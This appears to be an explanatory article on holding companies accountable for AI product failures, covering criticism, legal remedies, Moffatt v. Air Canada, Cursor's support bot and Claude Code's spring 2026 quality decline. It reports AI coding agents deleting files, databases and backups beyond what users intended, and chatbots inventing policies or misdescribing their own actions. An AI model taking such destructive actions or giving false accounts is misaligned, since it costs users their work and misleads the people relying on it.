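# Accountability for AI product failures: public criticism and legal remedy

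## Three responses to an AI failure: wanting it prevented, criticising the company, seeking a legal remedy

Accountability for AI product failures concerns when a company must answer for loss or harm that its AI system causes, to whom, and with what consequences. That company may be the developer, which makes the system, or the deployer, which offers it or uses it in its own service. Sometimes one company is both. The failures range from a support chatbot that quotes a non-existent refund rule to a coding assistant that wipes a database, and lawsuits have linked some chatbots to deaths. After a failure, people may want companies to prevent the next one, may criticise the company in public, or may ask a court or regulator for a remedy. People confuse these responses partly because one angry post often contains all three.

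An invented case helps to distinguish the three responses. For a year, a freelance translator has paid $20 a month for an AI assistant that can open, move and change files on her laptop. She asks it to give the chapters of a half-finished book consistent file names. It deletes nine chapters, about three months of work, without sending them to the recycle bin. She has no backup. She misses her deadline, and the publisher cancels her $6,000 fee.

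Failures much like this one do happen. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others about using AI for mundane tasks after Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus. The task was to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, and the files later came back through Dropbox, a file-storage service. Two months earlier Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. (An agent is an AI system that carries out actions for its user as well as producing text.)

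### Wanting the failure prevented

A person who wants the translator's loss prevented only has to think that it was bad and that something could have averted it. Nobody has to have behaved badly, and the company's own engineers may want it prevented as much as the translator does. The engineers and their managers make most of the decisions, though a legislature or regulator can compel them to act. No standard of proof applies because nobody is being accused. The engineers work from estimates of how often the assistant deletes the wrong thing, how much users lose when it does, and what a safeguard would cost.

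Safeguards can inconvenience users. Claude Code lets users decide when the agent must ask permission, as Fortune (2026) explained in an article on the risks of AI coding tools, but some programmers prefer to let it act alone, partly to save time. Saying "they should have prevented it" therefore leaves open how much prevention was needed and who should have been inconvenienced. A prompt before every deletion would irritate people who delete files all day. A waiting period before deletion becomes permanent seems much better, since it hardly affects users' work and lets them recover files they still need.

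If the wish succeeds, the product changes. The translator gets nothing back, unless the company also happens to hold a copy of her chapters.

### Criticising the company

Public criticism is open complaint or reporting that blames a company, whether or not it broke a law. A bad outcome alone does not justify it; the company must have done something it should not have done, or failed to do something it should have. If a power surge had corrupted the chapters halfway through the renaming, the translator could want sturdier software but would have nobody to blame.

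Critics usually want an explanation from the company as well as someone to blame. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union by the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the translator's case, the actor is the company. The forum might be a court, but Bovens also counts journalists and allows for customers and interest groups.

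For Bovens, an actor is accountable to a forum only if it could face consequences, though the forum need not impose any. Without that possibility, he argues, the actor is merely giving out information. In his terms, a company that publishes a monthly reliability report for no particular audience is transparent but not yet accountable. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as the damage bad publicity does to a career. For companies, the main informal consequence is reputational loss, meaning what they lose when customers, staff, partners or investors trust them less.

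By this definition, public criticism is a fairly weak form of accountability. Bovens left open whether clients and civic groups count as full forums, because they often cannot judge or sanction. He allows the obligation to explain to be informal, but an informal obligation lasts only as long as the company feels it. Anthropic had not responded to Fortune's request for comment on the 2026 article when the magazine went to press, and a reporter cannot compel a reply. There is also no agreed standard of proof. Readers decide for themselves and can blame a company on the basis of a screenshot, although a critic who publishes false facts risks a defamation claim.

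Bovens was writing about public bodies, whose clients often have nowhere else to go, whereas a company's customers can leave. The economist Albert Hirschman built his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* on the difference between leaving (exit) and complaining in the hope of improvement (voice). Exit is powerful where competitors exist, but it carries little information. If the translator cancels, the company loses $20 a month and may not know whether she left over the failure or the price. If she writes to the company or posts an account of what happened, its engineers find out which command went wrong.

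Complaining (voice) takes a customer more effort than leaving (exit). She may spend an evening writing up the problem, and most of the benefit goes to other customers, so she could rationally decide not to bother. Exit and voice also affect each other. A company takes a complaint more seriously from someone who could leave, but it hears less about what is wrong if its best-informed customers leave quietly. Customers also complain to one another, and managers often notice this discontent and react before anyone organises a protest.

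In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2016) offer a reason why a company might answer a complaint it could ignore. They model voice, or complaining to the company, as part of a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they want to go on dealing with each other. Their model predicts more voice in concentrated markets, where a few sellers dominate. Economists disagree about whether such pressure could replace legal liability, but it does sometimes get results.

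In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live production database of a user named Lemkin. After Lemkin complained publicly, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to Fortune (2025), Masad announced that Replit now separated development databases from production ones automatically, had improved its rollback systems, and was developing a mode in which the agent plans without touching live code.

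Another followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, had deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. In a post on X, quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, he blamed a whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds the safeguards. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but Tom's Hardware reported that it restored the data within days, apparently in full. Railway also broadened its policy of holding deleted data for 48 hours.

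The restored database is a case of voluntary redress, meaning a refund, credit or fix that a company gives without a legal order. The timing suggests that publicity helped but does not prove it, since Railway had its own reasons to search for a paying customer's data. Both complaints also reached the press, so a translator with 200 followers would probably get less from complaining publicly.

### Seeking a legal remedy

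A legal remedy is what a court, tribunal or regulator can order. To claim one, the translator needs a cause of action, which is the set of facts the law requires for such a claim. Five bodies of law might give her a cause of action, but neither her loss alone nor her anger, however justified, is enough.

The translator could start with contract law, because she has a contract with the company. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, and most users of AI products enter into one when they sign up. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for instance, anyone who accesses the service agrees to a contract with the company. The translator would have to identify a promise that the company broke, but she generally would not have to show that it had been careless. However, the company wrote the contract, and sellers of software commonly disclaim promises about quality and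 cap the sum they will pay. Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from the standpoint of a consumer in the EU and found new grounds for concern about responsibility, liability and rights. Earlier research had shown that people do not really understand the terms they accept.

Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to enter a contract. If the sales page had falsely said that users could undo every change, and the translator had subscribed because of it, she would have a claim that does not depend on any promise in the terms. A boast such as "the smartest assistant you will ever use" would not normally count as misrepresentation, because courts treat it as sales talk.

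Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. The translator would need to show that the company owed her that duty, that a careful company would have added a safeguard such as a confirmation step, and that the safeguard would have saved her chapters. Even then she might recover little. Courts in many places are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and they may reduce an award if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the loss, as the translator's lack of a backup might have.

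Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. It applies mainly in product liability, the legal responsibility of a maker or seller for harm that a defective product causes. Lawmakers and judges developed these rules with exploding bottles and faulty brakes in mind. Whether an AI assistant counts as a product, and whether these rules cover the loss of files, depends on where the translator lives.

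Consumer-protection law prohibits misleading or unfair dealing with consumers and sets the quality that sellers owe them. A regulator can often enforce it, so that no customer has to sue, and in many countries a company cannot use its terms to take away certain consumer rights. But these laws often protect only people who buy for private purposes, and she bought the assistant for her business.

### What a court or regulator can order

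Four remedies matter most in disputes over AI products, and each would do something different for the translator.

- **Damages** are money ordered to make good a loss. She would ask for the $6,000 fee, and perhaps for the cost of redoing the work.
- **Restitution** is the return of money that the company should not have received. Here that means at most her subscription, $240 for the year.
- **An injunction** is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge might order the company to add a confirmation step, which would protect other users and leave her chapters where they are.
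- **A civil penalty** is money that the company pays to the state for breaking a rule, whatever any one victim lost. She would normally see none of it.

According to U.S. Courts, the website of the American federal judiciary, a court can issue a declaratory judgment, which settles the parties' rights without ordering anyone to do anything. Damages can cover direct costs, such as lost wages, and subjective harm, such as mental anguish. If the defendant did wrong but the plaintiff, the person who sues, suffered almost no harm, the award may be nominal, for example $1. Punitive damages, which punish the defendant and warn others, are generally available only where a statute authorises them.

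### From complaint to judgment

Most of the later cases are American, and it helps to know how far along a lawsuit is when a newspaper reports it. The plaintiff begins by filing a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the complaint describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction (the power to hear the case) and asks for relief. The plaintiff then serves a copy on the defendant. Everything in a complaint is an allegation that the plaintiff's lawyers think they can prove but nobody has tested yet.

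The translator's claim would probably belong in a state court, quite possibly a small-claims one, because a claim under state law between residents of different states can go to federal court only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Many losses from AI products are no larger than hers. A class action, one lawsuit brought for many people with similar claims, can make such cases worth a lawyer's time.

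In federal court the defendant generally has 21 days to answer the complaint. Before answering, it may file a motion to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case because the alleged facts, even if true, support no legal claim. It can also seek dismissal because the court lacks jurisdiction, because the plaintiff did not serve the papers properly, or because the plaintiff lacks standing, meaning that she cannot show a harm of her own connected to the matter. A judge who refuses to dismiss for lack of a valid claim has decided only that the claim would be valid if the alleged facts were true, though headlines tend to suggest that the company has lost the case.

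Discovery comes next, and it gives a plaintiff access to evidence that public critics cannot demand. Each side must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath. The translator could learn how many users had reported deletions before hers and what the engineers wrote to each other about them. The public might not learn this, because evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record. Either side can then move for summary judgment, arguing that the judge should decide the case without a trial because no real dispute about the facts remains and the law clearly favours that side.

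If the case goes to trial, the plaintiff must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence, which means convincing the jury, or a judge sitting alone, that the defendant is more likely than not responsible. This standard is far lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require. The court enters a judgment after the trial. However, judges resolve or the parties settle the overwhelming majority of cases before trial, and the terms of a settlement often stay secret. A plaintiff may therefore receive money without any public finding about what the company did.

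### Why one response does not imply another

A company that should have prevented a failure does not necessarily owe compensation for it, though people often infer one from the other. For the translator to recover her loss, the company must have owed her a legal duty and breached it, the breach must have caused the loss, the law must compensate that kind of loss, and no valid contract term may shift it back to her. A person can consistently hold that a delay before permanent deletion was an obvious thing to build and that the translator has no claim for $6,000. Conversely, under strict liability, a company may have to pay for a defect that no reasonable care would have caught.

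Criticism of a company can be fair even when its conduct was legal, though companies and their defenders tend to argue otherwise. Legal rules leave out a good deal that customers reasonably expect, such as candour after a failure. The translator may have no claim simply because the company drafted terms that excluded it, and it would be odd if those terms also freed the company from blame. Courts also dismiss cases for reasons unrelated to the defendant's conduct, such as bad service of papers. Bovens similarly notes that public bodies answer to many forums, which apply different criteria and so reach different judgements on the same conduct. He calls legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts work from detailed standards. Those standards also make it narrower than the other types. Showing that its conduct was legal therefore fully answers only the criticism that the company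 broke the law.

### What makes criticism fair

If legality does not settle whether criticism is fair, another test is needed. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement of the concept, draws on the political scientist Johan Olsen, who holds that accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and applying standards to conduct. A customer with a grievance can do a limited version of each.

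The facts have to be right, and an AI agent's account of its own actions can be wrong. Agents often generate explanations or apologies for what they did, and people quote this generated text as a confession. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work in his case, but he then recovered the data manually. First reports also go out of date. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Anyone who still relied on it after Railway's recovery would overstate the lasting damage.

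Critics also have to blame the right company. Bovens describes the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to tell who should answer for what. He was writing about officials inside one organisation, but a chain of suppliers creates the same difficulty. At PocketOS, Anthropic had made the model, Cursor supplied the agent, and Railway ran the storage. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor because its interface allowed destructive commands without confirmation and kept backups on the same volume as the data, so wiping the data also wiped the backups. He added that Railway actively promotes the use of coding agents. Many users on X replied that PocketOS had itself chosen to give critical work to an agent. These charges are compatible, because an agent issuing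 a destructive command and a cloud service carrying it out without a check are separate faults, and a customer's misjudgement would not excuse either of them.

Finally, blame should be proportionate to what the company could have known. The first time an agent deletes a production database, the company can plausibly say that it did not foresee this. By late 2026, after Replit and PocketOS, a company that sells an agent with the power to delete files can no longer say so. Users could read the same reports. Fadilpašić reported that Reddit users largely blamed the owner of the 48,000 files. A programmer named Grigorev, interviewed by Fortune in 2026 after an AI coding tool's error, spoke of "mistakes I made" and urged others to build safeguards into their work. Still, a company sees reports from all its customers and can change the default for everyone, while a customer usually knows only her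 own case and a few headlines. The translator can fairly blame the company for an assistant that deletes chapters without asking, but she should also mention that she had no backup.

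## Support chatbots that invented a policy: Air Canada and Cursor

An AI product can cost a customer money by giving a wrong answer about the company's own rules. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website misdescribed the airline's refund policy to a bereaved passenger. Air Canada denied responsibility for what the chatbot said, but the passenger took the airline to a tribunal and won C$812.02 in February 2024. In April 2025, an AI support agent at Cursor, whose coding agent later deleted the PocketOS database, told a customer about a login restriction that did not exist. Users complained on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Cursor accepted responsibility, and a founder apologised within days. If either company was answerable, it was as the deployer of the AI.

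### The bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the airline's reduced bereavement rate. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim that rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked the outbound flight for C$794.98 and, five days later, the return flight for C$845.38.

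The reply linked to a page with a different rule, under which passengers could not claim after completing their travel. Moffatt applied on 17 November, the day before flying home, so the claim for the second flight might have been in time even under that rule. The decision does not discuss this. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund but offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt said they did not accept.

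Nobody established why the chatbot gave that reply. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have been a scripted tool that displayed outdated text, in which case a person, not an AI, wrote the false rule.

### Negligent misrepresentation, element by element

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a cause of action. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, concluded that the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which is a false or misleading statement, made without reasonable care, that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. This matters for chatbot errors because courts are generally reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and negligent misrepresentation is an important exception. Rivers took the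 tort's five elements from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision about a man who accepted a job that his interviewer had misdescribed.

The duty of care was easy to establish. Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer, and Rivers held that this relationship required the airline to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. There was also little doubt that the chatbot's statement was misleading, since the airline's representative had conceded it.

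Rivers's reasoning on carelessness is thin. He had no evidence of how the airline had built, tested or monitored the chatbot. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. That is a good reason to think Moffatt reasonably trusted the chatbot, but it shows less about whether the airline took care. In practice, the false answer and the airline's silence about its precautions were enough for Rivers to find it careless. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be starting to hold companies strictly liable, in effect, for what chatbots on their own websites tell customers. A better-prepared company could still produce its testing records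 and argue that it had been careful.

The point about double-checking also settled the fourth element, reasonable reliance. The fifth element was loss caused by that reliance. Moffatt said they would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, and Rivers believed this because Moffatt had looked into the discount beforehand and then pursued the refund diligently.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but never supplied the relevant pages. Rivers therefore held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. The decision leaves open whether a company could use its terms to exclude liability for chatbot errors. Cassels, a Canadian law firm, expected some companies to try.

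### The chatbot as a "separate legal entity"

Air Canada's best-known argument was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this argument "in effect" implied the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the submission remarkable. Later accounts, such as a 2025 post by AI Global Tech, quoted his paraphrase as the company's own words.

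The airline's actual argument is hardly better. Under vicarious liability, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in their work, so Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a human employee. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, also read the argument as borrowed from vicarious liability.

Rivers rejected this argument in a few sentences. He wrote that the chatbot was interactive but still part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether a customer read it on a fixed page or in a chat window. He did not need to decide what sort of software the chatbot was, so his reasoning applies easily to systems that generate their answers.

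*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024) records an email discussion among legal academics within a week of the decision. Kelvin Low thought this part of the decision must be correct, because a company that chooses to make statements through a technology should expect to be liable for misstatements. Barry Allan wondered whether the airline's lawyers had borrowed from defamation cases in which courts held that Google was not responsible for its search results. Paul Daly pointed out that an employee had represented the airline and that the tribunal generally does not allow lawyers. The "remarkable submission" may therefore have been one employee's improvisation, which would make it poor evidence of how airlines plan to defend their chatbots.

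### How the award was made up

Damages in such a case should put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the false statement. An Air Canada agent had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way. The airline offered no other figure, so Rivers accepted it. Moffatt had treated C$380 as the full price of each flight. Rivers added the taxes and airport charges that every passenger pays, so the award was less than the C$880 claimed.

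He also made two small errors. He gave the total that Moffatt had paid as C$1,630.36, although the two ticket prices in his findings add up to C$1,640.36. He also added up the reduced price of the outward flight as C$474.23, when its parts come to C$464.23. The corrected sums are as follows.

| C$ | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 794.98 | 845.38 | 1,640.36 |
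| Bereavement fare with taxes and charges | 464.23 | 505.25 | 969.48 |
| Difference | 330.75 | 340.13 | 670.88 |

Rivers awarded C$650.88, so Moffatt lost C$20 to arithmetic. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025) describes the result as an order to honour a refund policy that the chatbot had invented. Such an order would have produced about the same sum, but Rivers did not find that the chatbot had changed the airline's terms. He treated the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights. He could have added that Air Canada did offer reduced fares, so Moffatt could have asked for one before travelling if he had been correctly informed.

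### How far the decision binds anyone else

The order binds Air Canada, and Moffatt could enforce it through the Provincial Court of British Columbia, but it is not a binding precedent. The Civil Resolution Tribunal is not a court, and it hears small claims of up to C$5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*). Its members can also re-examine their colleagues' assumptions. In a later case, one member reconsidered how the tribunal had been treating a type of airline claim that it had decided since at least 2021.

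Higher courts can review the tribunal's decisions, as the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025) shows. But Air Canada said it would comply with the ruling and considered the matter closed, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*.

Other judges may still find the reasoning persuasive. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and that makes it easy for other courts to adopt. The decision is not binding in South Africa, but Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, thought that courts there might well reason the same way, though they knew of no reported South African case on the point.

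### Later decisions in Germany and China

In June 2026, DLA Piper compared only one later judgment with Moffatt's, a German one. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company. In April 2025, Aesthetify's chatbot had described the company's two managing doctors as medical specialists, using three different titles. Neither doctor had the specialist training, and two of the titles do not exist. The association sought an injunction under the law against misleading commercial practices, which also covers misleading advertising.

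Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it answered. The company also said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own texts, which did not contain the error. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this defence in May 2026. The judges saw the chatbot as a technical means of communication over which Aesthetify had enough control. The company had proved this by stopping the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The judges relied on German precedent, chiefly a 2021 ruling that a company was responsible for contracts that its software had assembled without human help.

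Aesthetify tried the kind of argument that Allan had imagined for Air Canada, citing a German ruling on Google's autocomplete suggestions. The judges replied that the ruling concerned a different type of liability. The company also said that consumers know AI makes mistakes. The judges found no evidence for this and said Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. They left open whether a company is also liable for errors that a user provokes with leading questions.

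This judgment is much fuller than Rivers's, and it deals directly with a false sentence that no person wrote. However, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), it was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

In a Chinese case, by contrast, the court ruled for the chatbot's developer. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked the chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang showed it proof of the error, it generated a promise of compensation and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to Sixth Tone, the court ruled that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot make a binding promise, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Gowling WLG reported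 that neither side appealed the January 2026 judgment, and that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault.

The Hangzhou ruling is compatible with the ruling in Moffatt's case. Liang wanted the court to enforce a chatbot's promise, whereas Moffatt wanted compensation for a false statement about the airline's own service. Air Canada could easily have known its own refund rules, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot check every fact about every university.

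DLA Piper found no similar American decision. However, California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### Cursor's week in April 2025

On 14 April 2025, a developer noticed that switching between computers logged them out of Cursor, according to Creative Collaboration's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025). When the developer wrote to customer support, an emailed reply signed "Sam" described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, eWeek reported. Sam was an AI system, and Cursor had no such policy.

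The developer posted about it on Reddit. Others wrote that they were cancelling, and the developer said their workplace was dropping Cursor. Moderators then locked the thread and removed the post. Three hours later Michael Truell, a co-founder, replied on Reddit that no such policy existed and that the answer had come from "a front-line AI support bot". He later apologised on Hacker News. The real cause was a fault in how Cursor managed login sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Truell announced that the company would now label AI-written support emails.

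Truell wrote on Hacker News that Cursor had refunded the user who complained, while eWeek reported refunds for affected users generally. Truell was in a better position to know, so it is safer to assume that one person got a refund. All of this had happened by Thursday 17 April.

These customers combined Hirschman's exit and voice, because they cancelled in public and gave the reason.

### What a Cursor user could have claimed

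Cursor's users could have proved most of the elements that Rivers applied. Cursor sold them a service, the statement was false, and a customer who asks support about a fault can reasonably believe the reply. A careful company would arguably have checked its support bot against its actual policies. Some users were programmers using Cursor for work, which might weaken a claim available only to consumers.

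The obstacle to a legal claim would have been showing a loss. Someone who cancelled because of the email lost at most the rest of a month's subscription, which cost about $20. A user who had bought a second subscription for a second computer would have had a clear claim for its price, but none of the reports mentions such a person. An employer might claim for the hours its staff spent moving to another tool, but only if they did so before Truell's correction. The logouts might support a contract claim for poor service, worth a fraction of the monthly fee.

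Fortune reported that some users complained that Cursor had not told them Sam was a bot. They had little legal remedy. California's statute on undisclosed bots, in force since 2019, at the time covered only bots meant to deceive people into a purchase or a vote. Truell therefore probably gave the user who complained, within days, as much as a court would have awarded.

### The two outcomes compared

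Moffatt waited fifteen months from the first refund application to the decision. The airline had to repay the C$125 in fees, but nobody paid Moffatt for the time spent on emails and submissions. The Cursor user who complained only had to write an email and a Reddit post. The complaint reached the people whose opinion Cursor cared about, programmers who pay by the month and can switch to a competitor. A passenger who flies home once for a funeral can't put the same pressure on an airline. When Moffatt complained privately and attached a screenshot, the airline offered only a coupon.

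The tribunal's order benefited only Moffatt, so any other passenger the chatbot had misled would have needed a separate claim. The order did not require Air Canada to change the chatbot, though the airline had said a year earlier in reply to Moffatt's email that it planned to. As far as the record shows, Moffatt's complaint did more than the judgment to prevent a repeat. Cursor's labels, by contrast, reached everyone who wrote to its support address.

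Refusing the claim also saved Air Canada little money. Paying it in full in February 2023 would have cost C$880, and the airline ended up owing nearly as much and attracting publicity around the world. Sookman, quoted in *Proving AI's misrepresentation* in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, asked whether the airline should simply have settled. Cursor seems to have recovered quickly. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* records cancellations but gives no number. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, reported that eight months after the incident the company was valued at $29 billion and had an internal AI help desk that handled 80% of its employees' support tickets.

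Later claimants can quote the reasoning in Moffatt's case, though no judge has to follow it. Cursor's apology set no rule, and the company could drop the labels at any time. In *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, a later thread on Cursor's own forum, a user alleged that support had cited a non-existent clause in its terms to refuse a refund. The claim is unverified, but even if it is true, the user could not hold Cursor to anything Truell said in April 2025.

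Like Cursor, Aesthetify admitted the error and promptly fixed its chatbot. But it would not sign an undertaking that carried a penalty for any repeat. The Hamm judges held that without such an undertaking the risk of repetition remained, and they granted the injunction. While the injunction stands, Aesthetify faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it culpably repeats the false claims.

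## Claude Code's loss of quality in spring 2026: what criticism obtained and what users were owed

In spring 2026, Claude Code subscribers complained that the product seemed to have got worse while the price stayed the same. Their complaint was vaguer than those of Air Canada's and Cursor's customers, who could each point to a false statement. Anthropic at first attributed most of the problem to deliberate changes it had announced. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's postmortem of 23 April, then traced the decline to three changes Anthropic had made. By then the company had reversed or fixed all three, partly because of the complaints. It is harder to say whether Anthropic also owed its users money, because its terms promise almost nothing about quality and each subscriber lost little.

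### Three changes in seven weeks

Before Claude Code edits a file or runs a command, the underlying model writes out its reasoning. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much it writes. More reasoning usually produces better code, but it takes longer and uses more of the subscriber's allowance. Anthropic set the default to high when it brought its Opus 4.6 model to Claude Code in February. For some users, the model then reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium on 4 March. On 7 April it reversed this change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

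The reversal may have reached individual subscribers later than other users. According to VentureBeat (2026), Claude Code's changelog for 7 April mentions business plans, cloud platforms and customers who access the model directly with an API key, but not the monthly Pro and Max plans that individuals buy. By 23 April, everyone had the higher default.

A bug did a different kind of damage by deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. When a user leaves a session idle for more than an hour, Anthropic's temporary store of already processed text expires, and the model has to process the whole conversation again. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to make resuming these sessions faster and cheaper by clearing the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the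 software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current step disappeared. The agent kept editing with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, alongside a new model called Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every request. The model was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, no more than 100 in its final answer. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and the limit was meant to correct this. It also made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

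### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problem

The tests showed that lower effort slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks. Anthropic thought this was a good tradeoff, but it misjudged what its customers wanted. A dialog in the product told users about the new default, and the company later made the setting easier to see. Most people still stayed on medium, so the option to switch back evidently protected only the minority who used it.

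The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers, several layers of automated tests and the staff's own daily use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which Anthropic called a corner case, but some customers used such sessions routinely. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted eleven of them open on his own computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards they gave the faulty code to their automated reviewer, and Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had enough of the surrounding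 code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic had tested the length limit for weeks and seen no loss of quality. Engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations only during the investigation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The faults also affected different users at different times. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback.

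### From forum posts to a postmortem

The most influential complaint was an analysis that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, posted on 2 April on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. It covered 6,852 session files, with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. By its estimate, the model's reasoning had become much shallower since February. The model more often stopped early or proposed the "simplest fix", and it tended to start editing without first reading the surrounding code. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the report from the logs, as one commenter noted in *Issue*, a long discussion of it on Hacker News.

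Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April. He thanked Laurenzo for the care she had taken but disputed her main conclusion. He said Claude Code had stopped showing the model's reasoning on screen, which changed only the display. The stored transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, so an analysis of them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He acknowledged two real changes. Since 9 February Opus 4.6 had adjusted the length of its reasoning to each task, and since early March the default effort had been medium. Users who wanted more effort could type a short command.

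A commenter who claimed to have written the report made a more serious accusation in the same thread. This person wrote that Anthropic was varying the amount of reasoning with server load, had cut it to about a tenth for most of a month, and had hidden it so that nobody would notice. Others said they had cancelled or were about to. Some heavy users said they had seen no decline, and several described splitting their work into small steps and reviewing each one.

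Anthropic put the default back to high the next day, at least for some customers, but its public denials became firmer. Cherny replied on X to the charge of a secret downgrade, writing "This is false." On 11 April his colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company does not degrade its models to cope with demand. Three days later Fortune (2026) warned that Anthropic could lose some of the goodwill it had built among developers if the anger continued.

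Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the postmortem had done little to calm customers, some of whom said they had already cancelled. Several complained that Anthropic had "gaslit" them. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the fixes but thought a month was too long to wait. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, pointing to the postmortem.

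### What the critics got right and what nobody has shown

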